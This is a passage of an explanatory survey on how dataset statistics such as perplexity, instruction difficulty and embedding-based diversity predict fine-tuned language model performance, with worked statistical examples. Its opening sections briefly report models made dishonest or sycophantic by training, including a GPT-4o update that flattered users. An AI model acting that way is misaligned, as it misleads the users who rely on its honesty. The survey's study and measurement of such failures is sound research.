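# How well do dataset-level statistics predict the behavior of fine-tuned models?

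## What does it mean to predict a fine-tuned model from its training data?

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Developers use it to turn a general model into a coding assistant, a customer-service agent or a model that declines certain requests. The dataset shapes how the resulting model behaves, and developers can measure it before training. A dataset-level statistic is a number that describes the whole training set, such as how long its answers are on average, how varied they are, how highly a rater scores them or how improbable they are under the original model. A predictor is a rule that uses these statistics to forecast the trained model's behavior.

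Predicting how a fine-tuned model will perform could help a developer with ten candidate datasets train on only the good ones. *TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten full runs take about 30 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) in its setting, which centers on a model with 7 billion parameters. If six of the ten runs were going to fail, by its calculation, a good forecast would reduce the total to about 18.7 GPU-hours. These totals are small, but they grow with the model and the data. In the paper's example of a healthcare provider training on clinical text, one failed run may take hundreds of GPU-hours and leave the model worse than it was.

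A worse risk than wasted computing is releasing a model with a harmful change that nobody has noticed. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites a dataset of business skills that Anthropic used in training its model Claude Opus 4.7. The dataset looked ordinary, but it made the model more dishonest, which was discovered only after release. A change like this, outside the subject matter of the data, is a side effect. Tests before release catch a side effect only if somebody thought to test for it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and a small user trial, but none of the release tests tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw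 it three days after launch. The company mainly suspected the reward signals in a later stage of training, so a bad fine-tuning dataset was probably not the cause, but release tests could miss the effects of a bad dataset in the same way.

### Fine-tuning and its variants

In supervised fine-tuning the dataset is a list of pairs, each a prompt *x* and a response *y* that a person or another model wrote. The training program computes how probable the model makes each token (word or piece of a word) of the response, given the prompt and the tokens before it, and adjusts the model's weights to make those tokens more probable. The quantity it drives down is the average negative log-probability, or loss:

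$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

The loss falls when the model learns any regularity in the responses, whether that is a fact, a format or a tone of voice. This is one reason data about one subject can change behavior on another. Here, "base model" means the model before fine-tuning, even if its developer has already post-trained it.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight. It needs a lot of memory, because the program must store a gradient and some running averages for each weight, often at higher precision than the weight itself. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is the cheaper variant. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 article from an AI company, gives the formula: LoRA leaves each weight matrix *W* frozen and adds a correction to it,

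$$W' = W + \gamma BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two thin matrices and *γ* is a fixed scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 64, *B* has 64 columns and *A* has 64 rows, and together they hold about 524,000 numbers, or 3% as many. Only those change.

Relating data to behavior takes hundreds of trained models, so many researchers use LoRA, and their results may not carry over to full fine-tuning. The two methods come close on ordinary performance. Thinking Machines found that LoRA matches full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets and falls behind once the data exceed what its thin matrices can store. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) compared the methods in 72 matched settings. Full fine-tuning reached an equal or lower loss in all of them, but LoRA achieved a median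 of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. The best learning rate (the size of each adjustment) differs between the methods, by a factor of about 10 in Thinking Machines' experiments and about 33 in the experiments by O'Neill and colleagues. The same dataset can therefore give a good model under one training recipe and a poor one under another, even though any statistic computed from the data alone is the same in both cases. Most studies hold the recipe fixed for this reason.

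### Measuring the result

The thing to forecast is usually a score, and how researchers obtain it limits how well anyone can forecast it.

The simplest measure of a model's behavior is benchmark accuracy, the share of questions with a known answer that the model gets right. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape…*, tested their models on 12 benchmarks of mathematics, coding, general knowledge, examinations and instruction-following. Two of the 12 consist of open-ended requests with no answer key. For those, researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that rates the answers. Ye and colleagues give a judge a written description of the target behavior and have it score each response 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1. The model's score is the average over many prompts and samples.

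Judges are useful but noisy. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 of them on a standard set of paired answers. Where the human expert had a preference, the judges picked the same answer 79% to 85% of the time. Some of that agreement is due to chance, and Cohen's kappa, a measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was between 0.38 and 0.51. Random error in the judge's choices limits the accuracy of every predictor, because no statistic of the training data can forecast it.

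A common safety outcome is the refusal rate, the share of requests that the model declines. It should be measured on both harmful and benign requests, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on the harmful ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests on both. Other studies use multiple-choice questions. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions for each type of failure, such as sycophancy or deception. Each question had exactly one misaligned option, and they recorded how often a model picked it. They call this a proxy for what the model would do in open conversation.

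Measuring the effect of fine-tuning requires subtracting the base model's score from the fine-tuned model's, whichever score is used. If a model flatters users in 30% of conversations both before and after fine-tuning, the data did not change its rate of flattery. Chen and colleagues count a failure as having emerged only if the increase is statistically significant and larger than the drift from fine-tuning the same model on harmless data.

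### What a forecast needs as input

Predictors differ in how much they need before they can say anything, and the cost rises accordingly.

Some statistics need only the text, such as average length, the share of near-duplicates and the variety of the vocabulary. Embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and ratings from an LLM judge also require a model, but it need not be the one the developer wants to train. Statistics computed from the text alone take little compute, but they are the same for every base model, so they cannot explain why a dataset helps one model and harms another.

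Other measurements require the text and the base model but no training. They include perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under the model, and activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the text. They also include simple tests of the base model, such as how often it already picks the misaligned option. In one comparison in *From Data to Behavior* (2026), a forecast for Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, took 449 seconds on one GPU, compared with 2,519 seconds for the LoRA run it was meant to predict.

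A probe run starts the training and stops it early. Luo and colleagues train for 100 steps, which takes just under eight minutes on average, and record how fast the loss falls, how much it fluctuates and how stable the gradients are. These signals are informative because they depend on the data, the model and the training recipe together, but this also ties them to one setup. If the learning rate changes, the probe has to run again.

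The measurements that take the most compute need gradients for individual training examples or a collection of retrained models. An influence estimate, for instance, describes how the model's output would change if certain examples were removed from the training set or given more weight. One can also fine-tune smaller or weaker models on the candidate data and observe how they behave. Chen and colleagues include a forecaster that receives a table of weaker models' results after training on the same dataset. This approach requires training several models to predict one, so it is worthwhile only if the target is much larger or the outcome could be dangerous.

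### Correlation, forecast, intervention

People use the word "predicts" for three different findings, and much confusion in this literature comes from sliding between them.

The weakest kind of prediction is a correlation across datasets. Researchers train a model on each of several datasets, measure a statistic for each dataset, and report that higher values went with higher model scores. They already know all the scores when they look for the pattern. Harada and colleagues did this when they compared properties of ten training datasets with the gains those datasets produced.

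Predicting held-out cases is harder. Researchers fix the predictor first, then apply it to cases they didn't use to build it. Luo and colleagues chose their measurements and fitted their predictor on part of a set of more than 1,300 runs, then tested it on 370 others. How much such a test shows depends on what was held out. The 370 runs used the same base model as the rest, and the predictors for two other models each needed their own training runs. Chen and colleagues held out the five most capable of their 17 models and some of the datasets, so each test case paired a held-out model with held-out data.

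Neither finding shows what will happen if the developer edits the data. Testing that requires changing the data and training again, ideally with everything else the same. Chen and colleagues did this with UltraChat, a public collection of chat data, by removing the examples their signals had flagged. In *TuneAhead*, Luo and colleagues removed near-duplicates and outliers from the data after their predictor marked a run as a likely failure, and the benchmark score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. But they also lowered the learning rate and changed two other training settings at the same time, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the data.

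### Correlation, R-squared and error

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points in a scatter plot follow a straight line. It runs from −1 (a perfect falling line) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (a perfect rising line). Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the two orders agree. For example, if five datasets have statistics of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and their models score 50, 52, 54, 56 and 78, Spearman is 1 because the order agrees perfectly. Pearson is 0.83 because the last point lies far off the line through the others.

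Neither correlation measures the size of the errors. Suppose the true scores are 50, 52, 54, 56 and 58 and a predictor gives 57, 59, 61, 63 and 65. Both correlations are 1, yet every prediction is 7 points too high. Root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared error, is 7 here. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so errors of 1, 1, 1 and 5 points give a root-mean-square error of about 2.6, although their plain average is 2.

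R-squared compares a predictor's errors with the errors from always guessing the average score. It is 1 minus the ratio of the predictor's summed squared errors to those from guessing the average. A perfect predictor gets 1, one that does no better than guessing the average gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative value. The predictor that is always 7 points too high gets about −5. When the predictions come from the best-fitting straight line through the same data used to compute R-squared, R-squared equals the square of the Pearson correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 gives an R-squared of 0.36 and leaves 64% of the variance unexplained.

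The best measure of a prediction's accuracy depends on the decision it will inform. One of the simpler methods in *TuneAhead* extends the early part of the loss curve in a straight line. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.90 with the true scores, but their root-mean-square error was 7.43 percentage points, and only a third came within 3 points. The method might be good enough to sort ten datasets into better and worse, but it would be a poor guide to whether a given run will score above 55%.

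### Why the number of datasets sets the certainty

Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.6 between some dataset statistic and the fine-tuned model's final score, over 10 datasets of 1,000 examples each. The sample size for that correlation is 10, not 10,000, because each dataset yields one value of the statistic and one trained model. More examples per dataset would make each data point more precise but wouldn't increase the sample size.

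A standard approximation shows how little 10 points can settle. Transform the correlation *r* into

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

which has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n-3}$ for *n* independent points. For *r* = 0.6, *z* is 0.69, and with *n* = 10 the standard error is 0.38. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and transforming back gives a 95% interval from about −0.05 to 0.89. The data are compatible with a very strong relation and with none at all. With 30 datasets the interval would run from 0.31 to 0.79, and with 100 from 0.46 to 0.71.

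Harada and colleagues trained about ten base models on each of ten datasets. The resulting hundred or so combinations are not independent, because a dataset that is peculiar for one model is likely to be peculiar for all of them, so its points move together. Using more models helps show whether a pattern depends on the model, but is much less useful for showing whether the pattern would hold on a new dataset.

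Testing many statistics makes a spurious correlation more likely. With 10 data points, a correlation beyond about 0.63 in either direction is significant at the usual 5% level. Someone who tests 50 unrelated statistics with no predictive value should therefore expect two or three to pass by chance.

### Confounding

Even a correlation across many datasets can mislead if a third factor drives both variables. Suppose an LLM judge gives higher quality ratings to datasets with longer answers, and training on longer answers also raises the final score, perhaps because the test favors detailed replies. Ratings and scores will then rise together even if quality, apart from length, has no effect on the score.

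The usual check is a partial correlation, which estimates what remains once length has accounted for its share. Say ratings and scores correlate at 0.5, and each correlates with length at 0.7. The partial correlation is

$$\frac{0.5 - 0.7 \times 0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.7^2)(1-0.7^2)}} = \frac{0.01}{0.51} \approx 0.02$$

and almost nothing is left. How often length does this in practice is a separate matter. Norman and colleagues found hardly any preference for longer answers as such in their 21 judges: the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was at most about 0.01. They tested comparisons between two answers under a single set of instructions, so a judge that rates answers one at a time could still behave differently. Longer answers may also earn their higher ratings honestly, by containing more, and length would then still be tangled up with quality.

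O'Neill and colleagues found a real example of this when comparing models rather than datasets. Across nine base models, a measure of how sharply a model's predictions respond to small changes in its weights had a correlation of −0.90 with judged quality. But the measure also closely tracked model size, falling as models got larger, and larger models do better. After they controlled for size, the correlation was only about −0.15.

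A confounded statistic can still predict well as long as new datasets resemble the old ones. If long answers continue to get high ratings and models trained on them continue to score well, the rating will still predict scores. It fails when someone acts on it, for example by choosing highly rated answers that all have the same length. To test whether quality itself matters, researchers have to train on datasets that match in length and differ in rating.

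## Does the perplexity of the data predict how much fine-tuning helps?

A dataset's perplexity depends on both the text and the base model, and computing it takes one pass over the data. If it predicted the gain from fine-tuning, a developer could use it to rank candidate datasets for each model. Experiments published in 2025 suggest that low-perplexity data help more. This seems to conflict with a popular method of choosing training data, in use since 2023, that favors examples that are hard for the model.

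### Computing perplexity

The perplexity of a response *y* to a prompt *x* is the exponential of the fine-tuning loss *L*, the average negative log-probability per token:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x) = e^{L}$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. The average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is the perplexity, 4. A model that spread its probability evenly over four tokens at every step would get the same value. The minimum is 1, for a response the model predicts with certainty. A single unlikely token can raise the perplexity a lot. If the third probability were 1/1000, the perplexity would be 20.

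A dataset's perplexity is the average over its examples. It can only be compared with the perplexity of other datasets under the same model because, as Harada and colleagues caution, perplexity also depends on the model's tokenizer and pretraining data. A dataset with a perplexity of 6 under Llama and 8 under Qwen does not necessarily suit Llama better.

### Ten datasets and ten base models

The main evidence that low perplexity helps comes from Harada and colleagues. They completed 1,059 of 1,070 training runs on 12 base models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. Four of the models were built mainly for English, four for Chinese and four for Japanese, and none had been post-trained. The main analysis excluded two models because their evaluation conditions were inconsistent.

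The dataset comparison used the remaining ten models, each trained on 1,000 examples from each of ten English datasets. Three datasets contain general requests, two contain coding tasks, two contain mathematics, and three are subsets of FLAN, a collection of older language-processing tasks such as trivia and reading comprehension. The outcome was the average change in benchmark scores.

Datasets with lower perplexity under a given base model tended to produce larger gains. Harada and colleagues describe the relation as clear "in many tasks and models", so it has exceptions. The gains to be predicted also depended on the model, since some models improved with almost every dataset and others hardly improved with any.

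Example length predicted the gains less well. UltraChat and LIMA both average just over 390 words per example, but UltraChat raised scores on most benchmarks, while LIMA, a small collection chosen for quality and variety, had little effect. Alpaca also worked well, though its examples average only 122 words.

Similarity between the training data and the benchmark predicted the gains even less well. Harada and colleagues measured it with BERTScore, which compares two texts through the embeddings of their words. Its correlation with the gains was 0.112, which is not statistically significant and would account for about 1% of the variance. Subject matter still made some difference, since the two mathematics datasets produced their largest gains on mathematics benchmarks. BERTScore may therefore be a poor measure of the kind of similarity that matters.

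Harada and colleagues suggest that low-perplexity data work better because the model has less to learn and unlearn. When they fine-tuned one model, OLMo-7B, on a single dataset, its internal representations of examples from other datasets often became harder to tell apart. Data close to what the model already produces could plausibly cause less of this damage, but the experiment does not show that they do.

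The correlation is based on only ten datasets, and effectively fewer, because the three FLAN subsets share a source and a style. FLAN lowered scores on most benchmarks. If its perplexity is also high, much of the correlation could come from the difference between FLAN and the other datasets, and perplexity would be little help in choosing between two coding datasets. Harada and colleagues did not test perplexity on a held-out dataset. Luo and colleagues tested their own predictor on held-out runs and included perplexity among the baselines.

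### Perplexity and its rivals

Perplexity also depends on the length of the text, partly because a model has little context for the first tokens and more for the later ones. *Rethinking Perplexity* (2026), a paper on using perplexity to evaluate models, cites several studies in which perplexity becomes less reliable as texts grow longer. If the first ten tokens of every answer have a loss of 3 and all later tokens have a loss of 1, a 20-token answer has an average loss of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4, while a 200-token answer has an average loss of 1.1 and a perplexity of 3.0. The longer answer looks much easier to predict, although the two are equally predictable at every position they share.

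Harada and colleagues use datasets that range from 22 to 397 words per example, so this effect could be large. They compare the gains with perplexity and with length separately. Distinguishing their effects would require a partial correlation, and ten datasets are too few to estimate one precisely.

An older study had more datasets and tested perplexity alongside its competitors. Cao, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction Mining*, mixed examples from four sources in random proportions to make 129 training sets of 1,000 examples each, then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on every one. They measured nine properties of each set, including perplexity, the lengths of prompts and answers, vocabulary and the score from a reward model (a model trained to imitate human preferences). The outcome was the fine-tuned model's loss on 80 test prompts with answers from GPT-4. A linear regression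 gave this rule, in which a lower value means better data:

$$\log L \propto 0.0274 - 0.0078\,\mathrm{Rew} + 0.4421\,\mathrm{Und} - 0.3212\,\mathrm{Nat} - 0.1520\,\mathrm{Coh}$$

Rew is the reward score. Und, Nat and Coh are automatic ratings of how understandable, natural and coherent the answers are. The rule leaves out perplexity.

That is weaker evidence against perplexity than it looks. All 129 sets are blends of the same four sources, so their properties must be correlated to some extent, and a regression can drop a useful variable when others carry the same information. The rule also implies that more understandable answers make the data worse, which is a symptom of this correlation.

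Cao and colleagues fitted their rule to four data sources and then applied it to new ones, where it worked better on one source than on another. On OpenOrca, a large set of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the 1,000 examples that the rule rated best gave a test loss of 0.958, against 1.001 for 1,000 random examples. On Dolly, which people wrote, the rule's selection did slightly worse than a random one, with a loss of 1.043 against 1.041, although it did better on a second test set.

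### The case for hard examples

The rival advice rests on a score called instruction-following difficulty, or IFD. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, argued that perplexity mixes two things: how hard it is to follow the prompt, and how unusual the answer is as a piece of text. To separate them, IFD compares the answer's perplexity with and without the prompt:

$$\mathrm{IFD}(y \mid x) = \frac{\mathrm{PPL}(y \mid x)}{\mathrm{PPL}(y)}$$

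In the three-token example, the perplexity given the prompt was 4. If the probabilities without the prompt are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, the perplexity of the answer alone is 8, so the IFD is 4/8, or 0.5. A score near 1 means the prompt barely raises the answer's probability. A score above 1 means the prompt lowers it, often because the answer doesn't match the prompt. The method treats higher scores as a sign of harder examples, but it discards any above 1 and keeps the highest of the rest.

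*Superfiltering* (2024) uses this formula, as does later work such as *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026). Li and colleagues originally divided the losses without taking exponentials. The two versions agree on which examples score above 1 but can rank the rest differently. For example, suppose that seeing the prompt lowers the model's loss from 3 to 2 on one answer and from 0.4 to 0.2 on another. Dividing losses gives 0.67 and 0.50, which makes the first answer harder, while dividing perplexities gives 0.37 and 0.82, which makes the second harder. Two studies that both report selecting by IFD may therefore have selected different data.

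Li and colleagues first trained the original LLaMA-7B briefly on 1,000 varied examples so that it could follow simple instructions, then used it to score the 52,002 examples in Alpaca. On 100 prompts, human raters preferred the model trained on the top-scoring 5% 49 times and the model trained on all the data 26 times. With the top 10% of another dataset, WizardLM, the margin was only 37 to 31. Benchmark results were also mixed. The model trained on selected Alpaca data gained 11 points on ARC, a set of science questions, but lost 5 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

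The work that made "choose hard examples" popular also includes two control experiments that matter more for the dispute. Training on the examples with the lowest IFD gave the worst results of any selection method tested. Training on the examples with the highest perplexity given the prompt also did badly, well behind training on the full dataset.

In the top 5% of Alpaca by IFD, the most common requests were to write or generate a story, while in the bottom 5% they were to rewrite or edit a sentence. An edited sentence repeats most of the words in its prompt, so its perplexity might be 20 without the prompt and 2 with it, for an IFD of 0.1. A story prompt determines little beyond the topic, so a story in plain, predictable prose might have a perplexity of 5.5 without the prompt and 5 with it, for an IFD of 0.91. The story would count as hard by IFD even though its perplexity is low in both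 cases.

The method may also have succeeded partly because the data it selected resembled the test. Selecting by IFD shifts the mix of tasks toward stories, essays and explanations and away from small edits, and the test prompts were mostly general requests to an assistant.

The score is still used in two ways. *T-SHIRT* (2025), a selection method that builds on IFD, assumes that a higher score marks a more informative example. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), on code in the hardware-description language Verilog, uses the score to check for mismatched pairs and removes every pair that scores 1 or more. This second use would make sense even if hard examples had no special value.

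### Choosing prompts and choosing answers

Much of the apparent conflict arises because Harada and colleagues compared whole datasets on different subjects, while Li and colleagues chose among the prompts in one dataset. A cleaner test of whether data should fit the base model is to keep the prompts fixed and change only the answers.

Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, used a method called GRAPE. For each prompt, it gathers answers from several sources and keeps the one that is most probable under the base model. Their larger experiment used 350,400 prompts, each with at least two different answers, from the training data of two open models, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2. They trained three base models on the most probable answers, on random ones and on the least probable, and averaged six scores from tests of reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, coding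 and instruction-following.

| Base model | Least probable answers | Random answers | Most probable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.8 | 32.8 | 35.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 25.5 | 28.1 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 42.6 | 46.1 | 48.6 |

The order is the same for all three models, and the gap between the extremes is 5 to 6 points. Because the prompts do not change, differences in subject matter cannot explain the gap. This is better evidence than a correlation across ten datasets, though the chosen answers may differ from the others in length or style. The benefit also varied by benchmark. For Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning on the most probable answers gave scores 10.6 points higher than fine-tuning on the least probable on a mathematics benchmark, and 0.1 points higher on MMLU.

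Choosing answers that fit the model being fine-tuned also worked better than taking them all from the strongest model. In a smaller experiment on coding, logic and mathematics, Zhang and colleagues compared their selection with answers taken only from Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in their pool. Qwen2.5 7B averaged 56.7 when fine-tuned on the selected answers and 42.9 when fine-tuned on those from Llama 3.1 405B. The difference was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B, at 41.5 against 38.8.

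Lower perplexity is not always better, however. Zhang and colleagues also trained base models on answers from an already fine-tuned copy of the same model, which should fit the base model about as closely as any data can. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 29.4 after training on these answers, compared with 36.8 after training on the original dataset, and two other models also did worse. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of variety. Ranking datasets by perplexity alone would probably have put the self-generated one near the top.

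The findings on GRAPE and IFD can both be right. One could choose prompts whose answers the model cannot simply copy or infer, and then, for each prompt, choose the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Zhang and colleagues distinguish their method, which uses probability to pick answers, from earlier ones that use perplexity to pick prompts.

### A test that does not fit neatly

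*Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang et al., 2024) is harder to reconcile with the other studies. Xu, Jiang and colleagues had 19 open models answer the same 100,000 prompts, which gave 19 datasets that differ only in their answers. They fine-tuned five base models of 1.5 to 4 billion parameters on each dataset and ranked the datasets by the fine-tuned models' scores on two instruction-following tests judged by LLMs. They then checked how well several statistics, measured without fine-tuning, reproduced that ranking.

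Perplexity under the base model had an average Spearman correlation of 0.43 with the true ranking, ranging from −0.06 for Qwen2.5-3B to 0.63 for a 4-billion-parameter Llama model. With 19 datasets, a correlation of 0.43 for a single model has a 95% interval from about −0.03 to 0.74. IFD did much better, with an average of 0.84 and no model below 0.77. But Xu and colleagues count it among the measures that fail, on the grounds that it does not account for how well the data suit the base model. This is odd, because IFD is computed with the base model itself and its average correlation is close to the 0.89 of their own reward-based predictor.

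The direction of these correlations matters for the dispute, but Xu and colleagues do not state it. They probably ranked high values first, since they introduce perplexity and IFD as measures of difficulty and note that earlier work values harder data. If so, answers with *higher* perplexity made better training data for four of the five base models, which contradicts both Harada and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues.

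The outcome measure may explain part of this. LLM judges scored the models in open conversation, where detailed and varied answers can score well. Datasets with longer answers also tended to produce better models (correlation 0.59). All 19 datasets came from models trained as assistants, so none contained the terse, exam-like answers of FLAN. Perplexity may be good for identifying data that suit a model badly but much less useful for comparing reasonable datasets, though none of these studies tested that directly.

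Xu and colleagues also found that Gemma 2 2B learned best from answers by its own instruction-tuned version, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that self-generated answers did harm. The results may differ because the teachers were trained differently. Google had put the instruction-tuned Gemma through its own post-training, so its answers could carry skills that the base model lacked. The teacher in Zhang and colleagues' experiments was a copy of the base model that had only had ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

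### Which model should compute the score?

Developers also use perplexity to filter pretraining data, the much larger body of text from which a base model first learns. A small model can score this data for a large one. In *Perplexed by Perplexity* (2024), a model with 125 million parameters scored the text, and training on the filtered data raised a 3-billion-parameter model's average benchmark score by up to 2.04 points. The larger model also matched the baseline trained on unfiltered data in as little as 69% of the training steps.

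Computing perplexity with a small model instead of the base model works less well for fine-tuning data. When Xu and colleagues used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, perplexity's average correlation with the true ranking fell from 0.43 to 0.11. The correlation for IFD fell only from 0.84 to 0.76, perhaps because dividing by the perplexity of the answer alone cancels some of the differences between the two models. If perplexity is useful because it measures how well the data fits the model, developers have to compute it again for every base model.

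## Do diversity and similarity to the target task predict performance?

A dataset's perplexity is an average over its examples, so it can be the same whether the examples all differ or one example appears 10,000 times. Diversity measures are meant to capture that difference. A developer could choose data that resembles the target task, or the most varied data if they don't know what users will ask. Studies have found correlations of up to 0.97 between diversity and performance, but the 0.97 comes from the same datasets that guided the design of the measure. The studies also differ on which kind of diversity matters.

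### Ways to measure diversity

Lexical measures, such as the type-token ratio, count words. The ratio is the number of distinct tokens in a text divided by the total number, so "the cat saw the dog" scores 4/5, or 0.8. Long texts score lower because common words recur. Yang, Nan and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* by computing the ratio on 30 random tokens from each example and averaging the results. This average measures variety within examples but not repetition between them. In their tests, it was highest for datasets that consisted of a single example repeated 10,000 times.

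Distance-based measures compare the embeddings of examples. The most common one, the mean distance between all pairs, also barely changes when examples are repeated. If a dataset contains 100 different examples, each repeated 100 times, only about 1% of its pairs are identical, so the mean falls by about 1%. In Yang and colleagues' tests, such datasets had the same mean distance (0.634) as random samples of 10,000 different examples, but produced far worse models. The distance from each example to its nearest neighbor, by contrast, drops to zero as soon as every example has a copy, whether each appears twice or 200 times.

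Distribution-based measures describe how well a dataset represents a larger pool. Facility location, for instance, finds the most similar example in the dataset *A* for every example in the pool *V*, and adds up the similarities:

$$d(A) = \sum_{v \in V} \max_{a \in A} \mathrm{sim}(a, v)$$

A dataset of unusual examples gets a low score because little else in the pool resembles them, even if they differ greatly from one another.

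The Vendi score, which Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced in *The Vendi Score*, estimates how many distinct examples a dataset effectively contains. One puts the similarities between all *n* examples into a matrix *K*, with 1 for identical examples and 0 for unrelated ones, and computes the eigenvalues *λ* of *K*/*n*. The score is the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\right)$$

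Suppose a dataset has three examples, two identical and one unrelated to them:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues of *K*/3 are 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Their entropy is 0.64, and its exponential, the effective number, is 1.89. This is slightly below 2 because one kind of example is more common than the other. The score would be 3 if the three examples were unrelated and 1 if they were identical.

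The Vendi score handles repetition well, since copying every example the same number of times leaves it unchanged. But it depends on the choice of similarity function, and it ignores quality, so gibberish can score high. Friedman and Dieng recommend using it alongside a quality measure.

These measures are imperfect even as descriptions of diversity. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 of them on datasets that varied one property at a time: the number of topics, how evenly the examples were spread across topics, or how unrelated the topics were. No measure responded to one property alone. On sentences from Wikipedia, the Vendi score had an average correlation of 0.77 with the true order of the datasets, and the best measure reached 0.88. Mean pairwise distance did worse than several alternatives, and the researchers advise against using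 it. They also warn that a measure may correlate with model performance because it picks up something other than diversity.

### The NovelSum study

Yang and colleagues compared 11 existing measures as predictors of performance and then designed their own, NovelSum. They built datasets of 10,000 examples each from a pool of about 396,000 chat examples. Some were random samples, and others came from selection methods that favor diversity, such as repeatedly adding the example farthest from those already chosen, or drawing equally from clusters of similar examples. They made low-diversity datasets by repeating between 1 and 5,000 examples until they had 10,000. They also sampled from single collections, two of them outside the pool.

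They fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on 53 datasets and had GPT-4 judge the models' answers to two sets of open-ended prompts. They standardized the two scores and added them to get each model's overall performance, then averaged each measure's Pearson and Spearman correlations with that total. They repeated the analysis with Qwen2.5-7B and 25 datasets.

| Measure | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Type-token ratio | −0.27 | −0.30 |
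| Distance to nearest neighbor | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Mean pairwise distance (cosine) | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Facility location | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Vendi score | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| NovelSum | 0.97 | 0.90 |

Yang and colleagues examined which datasets each older diversity measure scored incorrectly. The type-token ratio was about the same for good and bad datasets. Facility location scores were too low for datasets of widely spaced examples, which produced good models. Distance-based scores were too low for datasets with many examples from crowded regions of the embedding space, such as mathematics and code. Examples there have similar embeddings, but a model may still learn something different from each.

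NovelSum therefore adjusts the sum of pairwise distances in two ways:

$$\mathrm{NovelSum}(X) = \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} \left(\frac{1}{\pi_i(j)}\right)^{\alpha} \sigma(x_j)^{\beta} \, d(x_i, x_j)$$

Here *d* is the cosine distance between two examples, and *π* is the rank of example *j* among the neighbors of example *i*. With *α* = 1, the distance to the nearest neighbor counts in full and the distance to the tenth-nearest counts one-tenth. Copies lower the score a lot because they occupy the top ranks and contribute distances of zero. *σ* is the inverse of the total distance from *j* to its ten nearest neighbors in the pool, so it is larger in crowded regions. If those neighbors are four times as close, *σ* is four times as large, and with *β* = 0.5 the distance between *i* and *j* counts double.

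### Was NovelSum tested on new data?

The formula was mostly tested on the same datasets whose misplacement inspired it, and it reached a correlation of 0.97 on them. The correlation also depends heavily on the values of *α* and *β*. On the LLaMA datasets, it falls to 0.81 with *α* = 2 and to 0.76 with *β* = 1, and the published settings are the best of those that Yang and colleagues report.

Repetition also makes the task easier. The LLaMA correlation covers 50 of the 53 datasets, and 24 of those 50 consist of repeated examples, which a developer would rarely need a formula to reject. A harder test is to rank the five methods in the main comparison that draw different examples from the full pool. On the published averages for LLaMA, NovelSum's Spearman correlation with performance across these five methods is 0.9, compared with 0.1 for mean pairwise distance. For Qwen, the two measures rank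 the five methods identically, so both correlations are 0.7. Five methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but NovelSum's advantage on realistic choices is clearly less certain than the table suggests.

The Qwen experiment shows that the measure can work for a second model, but it used the same sources and mostly the same selection methods, so it provides little evidence about other data. Yang and colleagues came closest to a forecast for a new dataset when they selected examples to maximize NovelSum. Over three runs, the resulting models averaged 1.55 on the combined score, compared with 1.32 for the best earlier method. These examples also came from the original pool, so the study doesn't show whether NovelSum would correctly rank a set of medical dialogues against a set of coding tasks.

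### Topics, tags and tokens

NovelSum treats each example as a single point. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) asked in *From Macro to Micro* whether diversity matters more at a finer level of detail, and whether it matters more in instructions or responses. They gathered 117,000 instructions from public collections and had Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron write all the responses, which kept their quality fairly even.

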